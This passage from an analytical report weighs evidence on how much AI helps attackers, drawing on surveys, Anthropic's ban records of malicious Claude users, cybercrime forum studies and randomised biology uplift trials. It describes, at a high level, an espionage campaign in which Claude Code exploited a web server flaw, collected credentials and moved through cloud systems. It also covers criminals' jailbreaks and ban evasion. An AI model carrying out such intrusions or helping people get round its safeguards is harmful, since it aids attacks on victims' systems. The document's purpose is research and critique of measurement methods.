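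Halcyon's 6% is also hard to reconcile with the 49% of Semperis's respondents who said they had used AI successfully for detection or response. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large. The samples differ, and the answers depend heavily on what each survey asked, because a company can use AI successfully without feeling that its defences have improved overall.

Each survey's advice fits its sponsor's business. CrowdStrike reports that 89% of organisations see AI-powered protection as essential, then describes its own AI agents for defenders. (This 89% is unrelated to the company's figure for the growth in attacks by AI-enabled adversaries.) Halcyon finds that only 25% of security leaders trust the general-purpose tools most of them use against ransomware, and concludes that they need "purpose-built ransomware defense". A commercial interest can influence which questions a company asks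 and which answers it puts in the headline, though it doesn't make those answers false.

### What surveys measure well

These surveys can uncover incidents that no other source records. SecurityBrief Asia's *AI-driven ransomware attacks surge, most go unreported* (2026) reports that the security vendor BlackFog found 1,174 publicly disclosed ransomware attacks in 2025, but 7,079 victims named on criminals' leak sites. Even the leak sites omit many victims who paid quickly. An anonymous questionnaire can reach those companies, which otherwise have little reason to disclose an attack. But respondents may not know how the attacker prepared, even when they are the only source on the attack.

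Respondents are much better informed about what the attack did to their own organisation. Someone in charge of security will usually know whether the company paid a ransom. Pogorelec reports that 59% of Semperis's respondents paid, and Proofpoint found 54%. SecureWorld's *The Evolution of Ransomware in 2026* (2026) gives a figure of 48%, from a survey that Sophos (2026) commissioned of 2,158 IT and security leaders at victim organisations in 17 countries. The 11-point range is too wide to be chance and probably reflects differences in who took part. But all three surveys suggest that roughly half of victims pay, and a company's accounts could in principle confirm each answer.

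Survey answers about money are less reliable. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, compares cybercrime surveys with surveys in which men report more female partners on average than women report male ones. In a closed population with equal numbers of men and women, the two averages must match, so some of the answers are wrong, and a few exaggerators can account for much of the gap. Estimates of cybercrime losses have the same weakness, because most people lose nothing and a few lose a great deal. Florêncio and Herley calculated that in a survey of 1,000 people, one claim of a $50,000 loss raises the average by $50, which adds $10 billion to an estimate for 200 million adults. They found that in many surveys one or two unverified answers supplied most of the total.

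This argument applies only partly to the AI figures. One exaggerated answer among 1,200 can change a percentage by less than a tenth of a point, so no single respondent could have produced the 84%. But nobody verified the answers in these surveys either. Random errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out, but a belief that many respondents share, such as that any polished phishing email must come from a chatbot, biases the result in one direction. For amounts of money, using the median limits the effect of extreme answers. SecureWorld gives Sophos's median ransom payment as $769,000, and one false answer of $500 million would barely have changed it.

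Questions about disruption also need careful wording. Semperis reports that 42% of respondents experienced business disruption, but THE Journal says every organisation in the sample had experienced it. Perhaps respondents understood the term more narrowly than the researchers who selected them did.

Surveys are also the natural way to measure perceived threat, since respondents know their own opinions best. CrowdStrike found that 48% of organisations regard AI-automated attacks as the greatest ransomware threat, and such results can help explain what companies buy. Halcyon's 78% can be used the same way, but its margin of error is about eight percentage points either way because the survey had only 100 respondents.

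## Observations of real misuse: developers' ban records and criminals' forums

Victims can rarely tell whether an attacker used AI, but the company that runs the model can, because it has the conversations. When Anthropic bans an account for using its model Claude to write malware, staff can read what the user asked for and what the model supplied. Outside researchers lack that access, so they study the attackers instead, for example by reading the forums where criminals trade advice. Both methods capture real misuse, but neither shows what the attackers could have done without AI.

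### 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose these accounts because they knew enough about the users' activity to classify it.

For each account, the team summarized the activity, identified the attack techniques and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' techniques under 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or stealing data. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques. The median user had Claude's help with 16 techniques.

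Most of this help was with preparation. Of the 832 users, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware, and about 65% used it to disguise files or code to evade security software. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network. Threat modelers can use these figures to see which steps attackers use a chatbot for, but not which steps they would have failed at without one.

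Anthropic also gave each user a risk score out of 100, which it describes as a way to assess how much AI helped these users plan attacks, but no part of the score compares what a user did with what he could have done without Claude. In a note on the formula, Guru and colleagues explain that the scores measure how concerning a case is and don't predict whether an attack will succeed. Up to 35 points depend on the user's own intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, another 35 on the model's capacity to enable the harm and the type of interface, and the last 30 on actual or potential impact. A skilled attacker therefore scores higher than an otherwise similar unskilled one, although he may need the AI less. However, Guru and colleagues found that removing technical skill from the score hardly changed the ranking of users (a correlation of 0.96).

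The study's most striking result is a rise in the share of users scored as medium risk or higher, from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The underlying change in scores may also be smaller than the jump suggests. Between a third and just over half of users scored above the cutoff for medium risk, so the cutoff must be near the middle of the users' scores, where a small change moves many people across it. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a rise of about six points in the average would produce the whole increase.

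Guru and colleagues say the growth came mostly from users who wanted help with activities inside a victim's network, and that these activities carry the highest risk weight in their scoring. If that weight is an input to the score, the link between these activities and high risk is partly a result of the scoring method. They also say the number of attackers using AI is growing, but they support this with shares of a sample chosen for its level of detail, which can't show whether the total number rose.

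### Verizon's analysis of the same records

Anthropic supplied 11 months of its ban data, covering 793 users, to the American telecoms company Verizon for its yearly study of data breaches. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that the median user sought help with about 15 techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50. It also reports that Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of the users, at most seven people, as high or critical risk.

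The two publications draw on largely the same accounts but leave very different impressions. Anthropic emphasises that 56% of users were at medium risk or higher by the end of the year, while Verizon emphasises that 99% were at medium risk or lower. Both figures can be true if nearly all of the 56% were at medium risk and no higher. The two ratings may also differ slightly, since Verizon describes the signals behind them somewhat differently.

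Verizon then asked whether attackers were using AI for rare techniques. For each technique, its analysts counted the malicious programs and hacking tools that MITRE lists as using it. The median observation involved a technique with 55 such programs or tools, and fewer than 2.5% involved a technique with one or none. Verizon concludes that AI's main effect so far is to automate and scale up techniques that defenders already know how to detect.

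This measure can't detect a new kind of attack, because it relies on matching activity to MITRE's catalogue of known techniques. Verizon acknowledges this, explaining that "rare" here means uncommon within the catalogue. Guru and colleagues found that everything they observed fitted the catalogue, but that it has no entry for what set the most dangerous users apart, such as having an AI agent run one stage of an attack after another.

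A low share of rare techniques also does not mean that uplift is low. A technique that appears in 55 known programs may still be beyond a particular beginner, and if a chatbot enables him to use it, the uplift for him is large.

Verizon also compared the ban records with its own data on breaches, which is the closest either publication comes to measuring an effect. Among 837 observations of users seeking help to get into a network, 44% concerned phishing. If AI made phishing much more effective against companies, the share of breaches that begin with phishing might be expected to grow, but it stayed at 16%. Verizon suggests that the help may not be raising attackers' success rate against the organisations it studies. The evidence for this is weak, because the share would also have stayed the same if phishing had become more effective while other ways in grew just as fast.

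### What ban records miss

These records include only attackers whom Anthropic caught. Someone who splits a task into innocent-looking requests may escape notice, and the records exclude people who use another company's model or run an open model on their own computer. The sample probably also over-represents heavy users. Someone who asked for only one phishing email would have left little to classify, so the median for all misusers is likely lower than 15 or 16 techniques.

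Both publications count accounts, although they call the account holders "actors". A banned user can return under another name, and several people can share one login. Without knowing how often each happens, nobody can convert 832 accounts into a number of attackers.

A ban could in principle reveal something about the baseline, meaning what an attacker would do without the model, because he must then carry on without it, switch to another or give up. But the developer can no longer observe him after the ban, so it would need help from other developers, the police or his intended victims to find out what he did next.

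Outsiders can't check the classification either. Anthropic published an interactive chart of the results but not the conversations or the summaries, and it has good reasons to protect privacy and avoid teaching criminals. Verizon's involvement doesn't provide an independent check, because Anthropic classified the behaviour before Verizon analysed it. Guru and colleagues report no test of how often two people would classify the same account in the same way, and they used Claude itself to grade users' technical skill. An independent team could reclassify a random sample of accounts under a confidentiality agreement and publish only how often its classifications matched Anthropic's.

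### The espionage campaign of November 2025

In its best-known case of misuse, disclosed in November 2025, Anthropic reported that a state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into organisations. It said the AI had carried out 80–90% of the work, but this was a share of tactical operations, such as scanning for weak points and trying stolen passwords. People chose the targets and made the main decisions.

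That share doesn't measure uplift. Software has long performed most of the operations in an attack. For example, a program that tries a million passwords does nearly all the work at that stage. If the group could already have used such a program, having Claude run it might have saved labour without making the attack more likely to succeed. The percentage also depends on what counts as one operation, because a thousand routine scans could count as a thousand operations and the decision about which files to steal as only one.

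Critics complained that Anthropic had not published indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that defenders could look for in their own records. Others doubted how well the method had worked. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) cites a rebuttal that suggested a high failure rate and reflected wider scepticism about the reported efficiency gains.

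Anthropic's June 2026 study described the group's methods in more detail. The group ran Claude Code on a computer set up for security testing and connected it to freely available hacking tools. Claude exploited a flaw in a public web server, collected keys and other credentials, and used them to move through the victim's cloud systems. It adapted to unfamiliar infrastructure, but a person directed the final download of data. According to Guru and colleagues, the group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

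These details make the account of the group's AI use much clearer, but they don't include how many attempts failed, how many hours people worked or how well the group performed before it had Claude. The study also contains no indicators of compromise. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with partners in government and industry, so some defenders may already have the information the critics wanted.

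This case is good evidence that a model can carry out most steps of a successful intrusion with little supervision, but a single case can't show how common such attacks are. It also makes the technique counts in the ban records less reassuring, because the group received the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users.

### How exploited flaws became "AI-related breaches"

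Verizon's most widely reported figure in 2026 was that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw, up from 20% a year earlier. This had overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way in. The figure was not based on the ban records, and it includes breaches in which the attacker did not use AI.

The confusion began with Verizon's own press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which reported that nearly a third of breaches start with vulnerability exploitation "in an AI world". The next day, CGTN ran a Reuters story, *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, report says* (2026), whose first sentence attributed the breaches to "AI-detected vulnerabilities". Devdiscourse's repost, *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says*,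 has almost the same headline, so the wording probably came from Reuters.

Hackread went further in the headline of *Verizon DBIR*, stating that AI had helped hackers exploit vulnerabilities in 31% of recent breaches. That figure is the share of breaches in which attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities, with or without AI, so it doesn't measure uplift.

Two similar figures may have added to the confusion. In the ban records, 32% of the observations about getting into a network concerned software flaws. That is a share of what banned Claude users wanted help with, so its closeness to the 31% of breaches is a coincidence.

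Verizon's data suggest other reasons for the rise. The US government keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. In 2025 the median organisation had 16 of these to fix, up from 11 the year before, and organisations fully fixed only 26%, down from 38%. About 80% of the listed flaws that attackers exploited almost every day had been public since before 2024. Attackers don't need AI to exploit old, unpatched flaws. AI may still have contributed to the rise, but the 31% figure doesn't measure how much.

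Verizon itself made a smaller error on its web page for the report, which puts "15%" beside a sentence about attack techniques supported by AI. The report's figure is 15 techniques for the median user.

### What criminals write about AI

Hughes and colleagues, from the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, studied criminals' own discussions using CrimeBB, a research collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. A keyword search found 97,895 threads begun between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. The count isn't limited to threads about AI, because the keywords included "model" and "prompt", and one matching post brought in the whole thread.

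The researchers used software to group the threads by topic, then read 3,203 of them closely. They chose 600 at random, half of them from across the topics. They used a language model to select the other 2,603 as relevant to "vibe coding", which means describing a program in plain language and letting AI write it. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

The researchers found a lot of interest in AI but little sign that it had changed hacking. Experienced programmers said it saved them time on routine code, much as it does in legitimate jobs. Beginners benefited little, because they couldn't spot or fix its mistakes and ready-made attack scripts were easier to use. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new software vulnerability. They also found few reports of success with "Dark AI", chatbots sold to criminals as free of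 safeguards, and one seller admitted that his product was just an unrestricted ChatGPT.

AI had made more difference to businesses that already depended on volume, such as networks of fake social media accounts, websites built to earn ad revenue, and romance scams. Even there, people did much of the work.

From late 2024, forum users also complained that jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) were hard to find and often stopped working within days. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough friction to limit misuse on a large scale. This matters for uplift, which depends on what attackers can get a model to do as well as on what it is capable of. Forum users also actively traded chatbot accounts and sought ways to evade bans, which is another reason not to count each banned account as one attacker.

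A later version of the study extends the data to July 2026. From January onwards, the researchers saw mass adoption of Claude for coding, mostly for the ordinary software that an illegal business needs. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get useful results without expertise, and many people finished AI-assisted projects but couldn't make money from them. Hughes and colleagues conclude that up to mid-2026 there was no empirical evidence of major structural disruption to the hacking side of cybercrime.

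A language model chose 548 (95%) of the 575 threads the researchers read for the 2026 update, so the update uses a narrower sample than the original study. In that study, the researchers warned that threads chosen this way would have been "wholly misleading" on their own, because they over-represented vibe coding and missed more common uses of AI. The update is therefore better evidence of what people who discuss AI coding say about it than of how much criminals in general use it.

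### Mentions of AI on Dread

Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied Dread, a discussion forum on the Tor anonymity network. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments written between February 2018 and January 2026 in nine communities about fraud. To measure interest in AI, they searched for 32 terms, including "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and the names of criminal chatbots.

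Only 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.30%, contained any of the AI terms. Of these, 62% were in a single community devoted to hacking, where AI terms appeared in 1.04% of the content. The community about exploiting banks had three mentions, and the one about laundering money had five. At the average rate they would have had about 19 and 33, so their small size alone doesn't explain the shortage.

Sundriyal and colleagues report that mentions rose from 1.4 a month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 a month afterwards. They divide the later total by 35 months, but December 2022 to January 2026 is 38 months, which would give about 27 a month. The increase is about twentyfold either way. The monthly figures don't adjust for total posts, so part of the increase may reflect a busier forum.

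The abstract describes AI as having "saturated" the communities where people build up their knowledge. That is a strong word for about 1% of the content at most, though a keyword count can miss a lot of use. The published list has no entry for "AI" on its own, so a post saying "I got AI to do it" would not count, and neither would a scam email written by ChatGPT and posted without saying so. But a post discussing a news story about deepfakes would count even if its writer had never used AI. The 0.30% measures how often people name these tools, not the share of fraud that involves AI.

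Sundriyal and colleagues interpret the silence in the banking and laundering communities more cautiously. They found no evidence that AI had transformed this work, but say they can't tell whether AI is of little use there, adoption is merely slow, or the people involved don't discuss their methods in semi-public spaces.

### Who doesn't post

The same uncertainty affects all research on forums. State intelligence services don't ask for coding advice on public message boards, and established ransomware groups have private channels. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their data exclude invitation-only groups and larger attackers, and that some activity may have moved to Telegram, Discord and YouTube. Forum research can miss groups such as Jasper Sleet, which Microsoft says uses AI to get hired, stay hired and misuse its access to employers' systems.

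Hughes and colleagues argue that major gains from AI would show up on the forums anyway, because someone would sell the new tools or teach others to use them. The forums are full of sellers, and a method that reliably turned beginners into hackers would find buyers. But a skilled group that has found a profitable use for AI has good reason to keep it secret. The absence of a market is therefore fairly good evidence that AI hadn't transformed what beginners could do by mid-2026, but much weaker evidence that it hadn't done so for professionals.

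### Attackers' mistakes

Security vendors see some attacks that never come up on forums. Selena Larson, a threat researcher at Proofpoint, argued at a conference in Dublin on 11 November 2026 that AI had often made attacks weaker. She called the idea that AI automatically makes attackers better at hacking "marketing nonsense" (Coker, 2026, *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*). In her own company's survey, however, 65% of ransomware victims said AI had made the attack more effective.

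Larson gave several examples. Proofpoint's researchers often find malware that doesn't work or does something completely different from what its code comments describe. TA4903, a group that specialises in business email fraud, used to write sophisticated lures, but since it adopted AI, its emails often don't match their subject lines or attachments, and some are blank. In August 2026, attackers used language models to turn published patch notes into code that exploited a chain of three browser flaws. The code often malfunctioned and produced so much suspicious activity that defenders could easily spot it.

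If TA4903's worse emails fooled fewer people, the group's uplift from AI was negative. But Larson gave no counts, so her examples don't show how often AI makes an attack worse.

Known cases of AI-written malware are also a biased sample, because analysts often recognise AI-written code by its flaws, such as comments that contradict the program. Suppose attackers use AI to write 100 malicious programs, of which 80 are competent and 20 are botched. If analysts recognise AI's involvement in half of the botched programs but only one in twenty of the competent ones, they will identify 10 botched programs and 4 competent ones. Most of the AI-written malware they know about would then be botched, even though botched programs are only a fifth of the total.

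The browser case may involve some positive uplift. Writing an exploit from patch notes takes skill, and a noisy exploit can still succeed against a company that isn't monitoring for attacks. Whether AI helped depends on whether the same attackers could have written a better exploit themselves in the time available.

### Is the disagreement a matter of timing?

Microsoft describes a faster change than the forum researchers do. In its *Digital Defense Report*, which covers July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) writes that attack timelines are shrinking, sophisticated capabilities are getting cheaper, and AI agents are starting to automate more of the attack process. It also says that AI has compressed the "security cycle" from days to minutes, a phrase that seems to cover defence as well as attack. Microsoft sees more than 165 trillion security signals a day, but they don't provide a baseline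 for comparison.

Microsoft's more specific statements are closer to those of the forum researchers. Microsoft says criminal services, such as the sale of stolen access, have lowered the barriers to cybercrime, and says only that AI is "likely" to compound the trend. *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (April 2026) noted that people were typically still running these attacks, and that attackers had changed their tempo but not their objectives.

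| Source | Period | What it observed | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guru and colleagues | March 2025 to March 2026 | 832 accounts that Anthropic banned | Undetected users and other models |
| Verizon's breach data | November 2024 to October 2025 | More than 22,000 breaches | Whether attackers used AI |
| Hughes and colleagues | November 2022 to July 2026 | Threads on cybercrime forums | States, professionals and private channels |
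| Sundriyal and colleagues | February 2018 to January 2026 | Posts and comments on Dread | AI use that nobody mentions |
| Microsoft's report | July 2025 to June 2026 | Microsoft's security data | What attackers would do without AI |
| Larson's examples | About a year to November 2026 | Attacks that Proofpoint studied | Competent AI-written attacks |

Most of these sources agree that attackers use AI mainly to do familiar things faster or on a larger scale. Verizon bases this on its count of rare techniques, Hughes and colleagues on forum discussions, and Larson on attacks. Anthropic also found that most of its banned users wanted help with common tasks, though it regards the use of AI agents to run whole operations as new.

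The sources disagree most about people with little skill. Guru and colleagues report that more low- and mid-skill users were using models in live operations, and that users were moving towards riskier activities without becoming more skilled. Hughes and colleagues found that beginners got little from AI. Both findings could be true, since someone can use a model during an attack without the model being the reason it succeeds. Anthropic's score doesn't separate using a model from succeeding because of it.

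Timing explains some of the differences. Verizon's breach data end in October 2025 and the Dread data in January 2026, so neither could cover much of what Microsoft saw in the first half of 2026. Anthropic and Hughes and colleagues both observed a change around the turn of the year. The share of medium- and high-risk users in Anthropic's data was higher in the six months to March 2026, and Hughes and colleagues found that criminals on the forums began adopting Claude in large numbers in January.

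But timing can't explain all of them. The extended forum study covers a few days beyond Microsoft's reporting period and still finds no major disruption, and Larson was describing AI's mistakes in November 2026. More likely, the sources cover different attackers. Forums attract beginners and small-time fraudsters, while Microsoft also tracks states and organised criminal groups, which have the skill to check a model's work and the money to build tools around it.

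If so, AI may be helping capable attackers considerably and beginners only a little, contrary to the common fear that it will turn amateurs into experts. Newer models could change this, because an agent that completes a whole attack by itself leaves fewer mistakes for a beginner to fix. The forum data end in July 2026 and the ban records in March, so they contain little or no evidence about models released since.

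## Randomised trials of AI help

Ban records and forum posts show that criminals use AI, but not what they would have achieved without it. Researchers can study this by comparing volunteers who have AI with volunteers who don't, and in February 2026 two teams published such experiments on people with little training in biology. Their main results seem to contradict each other. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found that AI gave novices no significant advantage in completing a laboratory workflow. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reported that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate at tasks on a computer.

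### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong's team ran its trial at Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology. The team recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, the team used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate.

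Volunteers were told the goal of each task but not how to reach it. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it passed.

| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
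| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The team chose the last row as its main outcome before the trial began. Only four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks. The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time.

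The evidence for a benefit is strongest for growing cells. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average, and its higher success rate narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in success rates was wider (80% against 63%) and significant (P = 0.025). But excluding people who dropped out can make randomised groups less comparable, and this was one of several comparisons the team tested without correcting for multiple comparisons.

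People with AI also got further. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the group without AI on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people did the steps in sequence, so an early lead tends to persist.

After seeing the results, the team pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. The model estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 (under the model, the true value has a 95% probability of being in this range). The 1.42 is a prediction for a hypothetical new task, so it doesn't apply to the whole workflow. For the three core tasks together, the model gave 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), with a 78% probability that AI helped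 at all.

### What the trial could have detected

Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish. When planning the trial, they assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. In a companion survey, biology experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 12% without AI and 27% with it. In a post on the site of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a co-author of the trial writes that the outcome surprised most of the forecasters and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat.

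With so few successes, the trial could only have detected a very large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the customary 5% threshold, a study needs the true difference to be about 2.8 standard errors. The standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in the difference between two groups. For n people in each group:

standard error = √[p0(1 − p0)/n + p1(1 − p1)/n]

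With 76 people per group and success rates of 6.6% without AI (p0) and 22% with it (p1), the standard error is 5.5 percentage points. Multiplying that by 2.8 gives about 15.5 points, almost exactly the gap between the two rates. AI would therefore have had to more than triple the success rate for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues' own estimate of the trial's power is higher, but they still put the chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant a success rate of about 12%, at only 36%. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would take about 320 people in each group.

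One or two lucky participants can also swing the result, as Active Site acknowledges. If three more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio of success rates would have been 1.38 instead of 0.79.

The null result therefore doesn't show that uplift is absent. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points, which includes a doubling of the success rate but excludes the 15-point rise that forecasters expected. The trial is still good evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models for volunteers like these.

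### Questions on a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 people on eight sets of biology tasks. Six were written questions, on subjects such as what had gone wrong in a virology experiment, and two were longer problems that required programming. Volunteers had up to 90 minutes for most questions and up to 13 hours for the longest problem. Those with AI could use several leading models at once and compare their answers.

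The figure of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so they rise faster than p does. With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which still left about five in six answers wrong. Their accuracy was therefore about 3.4 times as high with AI, rather than 4.16 times.

Results varied by test. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting, the average score was 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. On a test about working with human pathogens, the averages were 10.4% and 41.3%. But on the longest virology problem, people with AI scored 53.4% and people without it 58.2%. Only about 15 people attempted that problem, so the difference could easily be chance. Everyone had received the key research paper for it, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of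 AI's advantage. If so, part of the uplift on other tests came from finding information quickly.

This study was a randomised trial only for the 47 people with technical backgrounds who worked on the programming problems. The other ten, with degrees in subjects such as English and film, answered all the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. This design compares each person's results with and without AI, so differences in ability largely cancel out. However, six of the eight sets of results depend on these ten people, however many questions they answered.

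Zhang and colleagues also report that novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four tests with expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had 90 minutes on most of these tests. The comparison shows that AI can make up for a lot of missing knowledge when novices have plenty of time, but not that novices with AI know more than experts.

On most tests, the models alone did better than novices using them. In molecular biology, for example, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. The uplift on these questions therefore depends heavily on how often a person passes on the model's answer unchanged.

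### Why the headlines differ

The two experiments differ most in their tasks. For a written question, the volunteer only has to submit an answer, which a model can supply directly. In a laboratory, the volunteer has to carry out the advice by hand, notice when something has gone wrong and try again. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' experiment rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows what to do with one's hands.

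The choice of outcome also affects the estimate. Hong and colleagues' main measure required success at three difficult tasks, so help with two of them didn't count if the participant failed the third. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each question separately. They also allowed only 90 minutes, compared with up to 156 hours in Hong and colleagues' trial, so participants with only a search engine had little time to learn from repeated failures. AI may mainly save time, which would fit the faster success at growing cells.

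Some of the remaining contrast comes from reporting a ratio instead of a difference.

| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Difference (points) | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Hong and colleagues, growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.6 | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, overall accuracy | about 5% | about 17% | about +12 | about 3.4 | 4.16 |
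| Zhang and colleagues, virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 |

In percentage points, AI helped about as much with growing cells as with Zhang and colleagues' questions overall. The ratios are very different because the baselines are. More than half of the internet group could already grow cells, so the ratio could not exceed 1.8, whereas a baseline of 5% allows a ratio of up to 20.

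The laboratory result is more relevant to the risk of biological weapons than the written tests, because an attacker has to make the weapon. The written tests are better evidence that AI has weakened one barrier, lack of knowledge. How much that matters depends on how many would-be attackers fail for lack of knowledge, which neither experiment measured.

### Smaller and earlier trials

The Los Alamos pilot of December 2025 is the study most similar to the laboratory trial. The group with ChatGPT led early, but its lead had nearly disappeared after a second attempt, when four people with ChatGPT and three without it had finished. Chemical analysis confirmed the intended product for three people with ChatGPT and two without it.

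Romero-Severson and colleagues also helped volunteers who got stuck, so the success rates don't measure what either group could do without that help. They concluded that their task was too easy to reveal much, and recommended one that almost nobody can complete without AI. But Hong and colleagues' experience shows that when almost nobody succeeds in either group, a trial needs hundreds of people to detect a difference. Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggested dividing the work into segments that everyone attempts, even after failing an earlier one, which would keep a hard task informative.

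The pilot also showed how AI can hinder a beginner. In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The model used in the pilot itself made few such errors, but its long answers slowed people down.

A RAND study is now mainly of historical interest. According to Gupta and colleagues, RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and published the results in 2024. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (P = 0.64). However, a trial with 15 teams could have detected only a very large effect, and the models dated from the summer of 2023.

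Gupta's own team at Amazon ran a planning study with three groups. The first wrote plans without a model and revised them with one the next day, the second only wrote plans without a model, and the third had a model from the start. The study found a confirmed uplift only for radiological weapons. Comparing plans written from scratch with and without a model is a fair test of the model. Comparing the first group's plans before and after revision is a weaker test, because the revised plans also had an extra day's work and no group revised its plans without a model.

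All these results concern biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and they don't transfer easily to hacking. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners included work on cybersecurity, but biology was the largest field, with six. A cyberattack happens entirely on computers, so an AI agent can carry out its own advice. The gap between knowing and doing that held back the laboratory volunteers may therefore be much smaller. But a live network has defenders, unlike a test question. A trial of AI help with hacking would need its own tasks, baseline and threat model.

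### Funding, registration and data

Registering a trial means publishing its plan before the results are known, so that researchers can't quietly switch to a more favourable outcome measure later. The recent studies differ sharply in whether they were registered and in what they released.

| Study | Funding and support | Registration | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio, David and Lucile Packard Foundation | Trial registered before it began, analysis plan before unblinding | Registration, analysis plan and code |
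| Zhang and colleagues | No funder named; led by staff of Scale AI and SecureBio | None mentioned | Summary results for each test |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Los Alamos's own research funds; OpenAI provided access to its models | None mentioned | Pass or fail for every participant |
| Gupta and colleagues | Led by Amazon staff, with the consultancy Nemesys Insights | Framework calls for criteria set in advance | Criteria and summary findings |

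AI developers have an indirect financial link to Hong and colleagues' trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they set up. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues write that the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. They also thank staff at six AI developers for help with design and operations.

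Because the trial was registered, readers can see how the team changed its plan. After the trial ended, the team lowered the pass mark for producing a virus because volunteers had received too little material to reach the original one. It also replaced its planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. It made both changes before learning who was in which group, so it could not have chosen either to favour a particular result.

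Scale AI supplies data and testing services to AI developers, and SecureBio is a biosecurity nonprofit. Several members of Zhang's team helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, on which the team reports one of the largest gains. The test's creators have an interest in showing that it matters, though this doesn't explain a fivefold difference in scores. One of Zhang's co-authors also sat on the committee that decided which volunteers in the laboratory trial counted as having followed the protocol, so the two February papers don't come from opposing groups.

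### Volunteers and attackers

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 practitioners and conducted 16 interviews. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company. Two of the paper's co-authors also worked on the laboratory trial, so the interviews aren't a fully independent check on it. The paper identifies nine recurring problems. Most are familiar from trials in medicine and economics, but Paskov and colleagues regard one as specific to language models, namely that the system being tested can change during the study.

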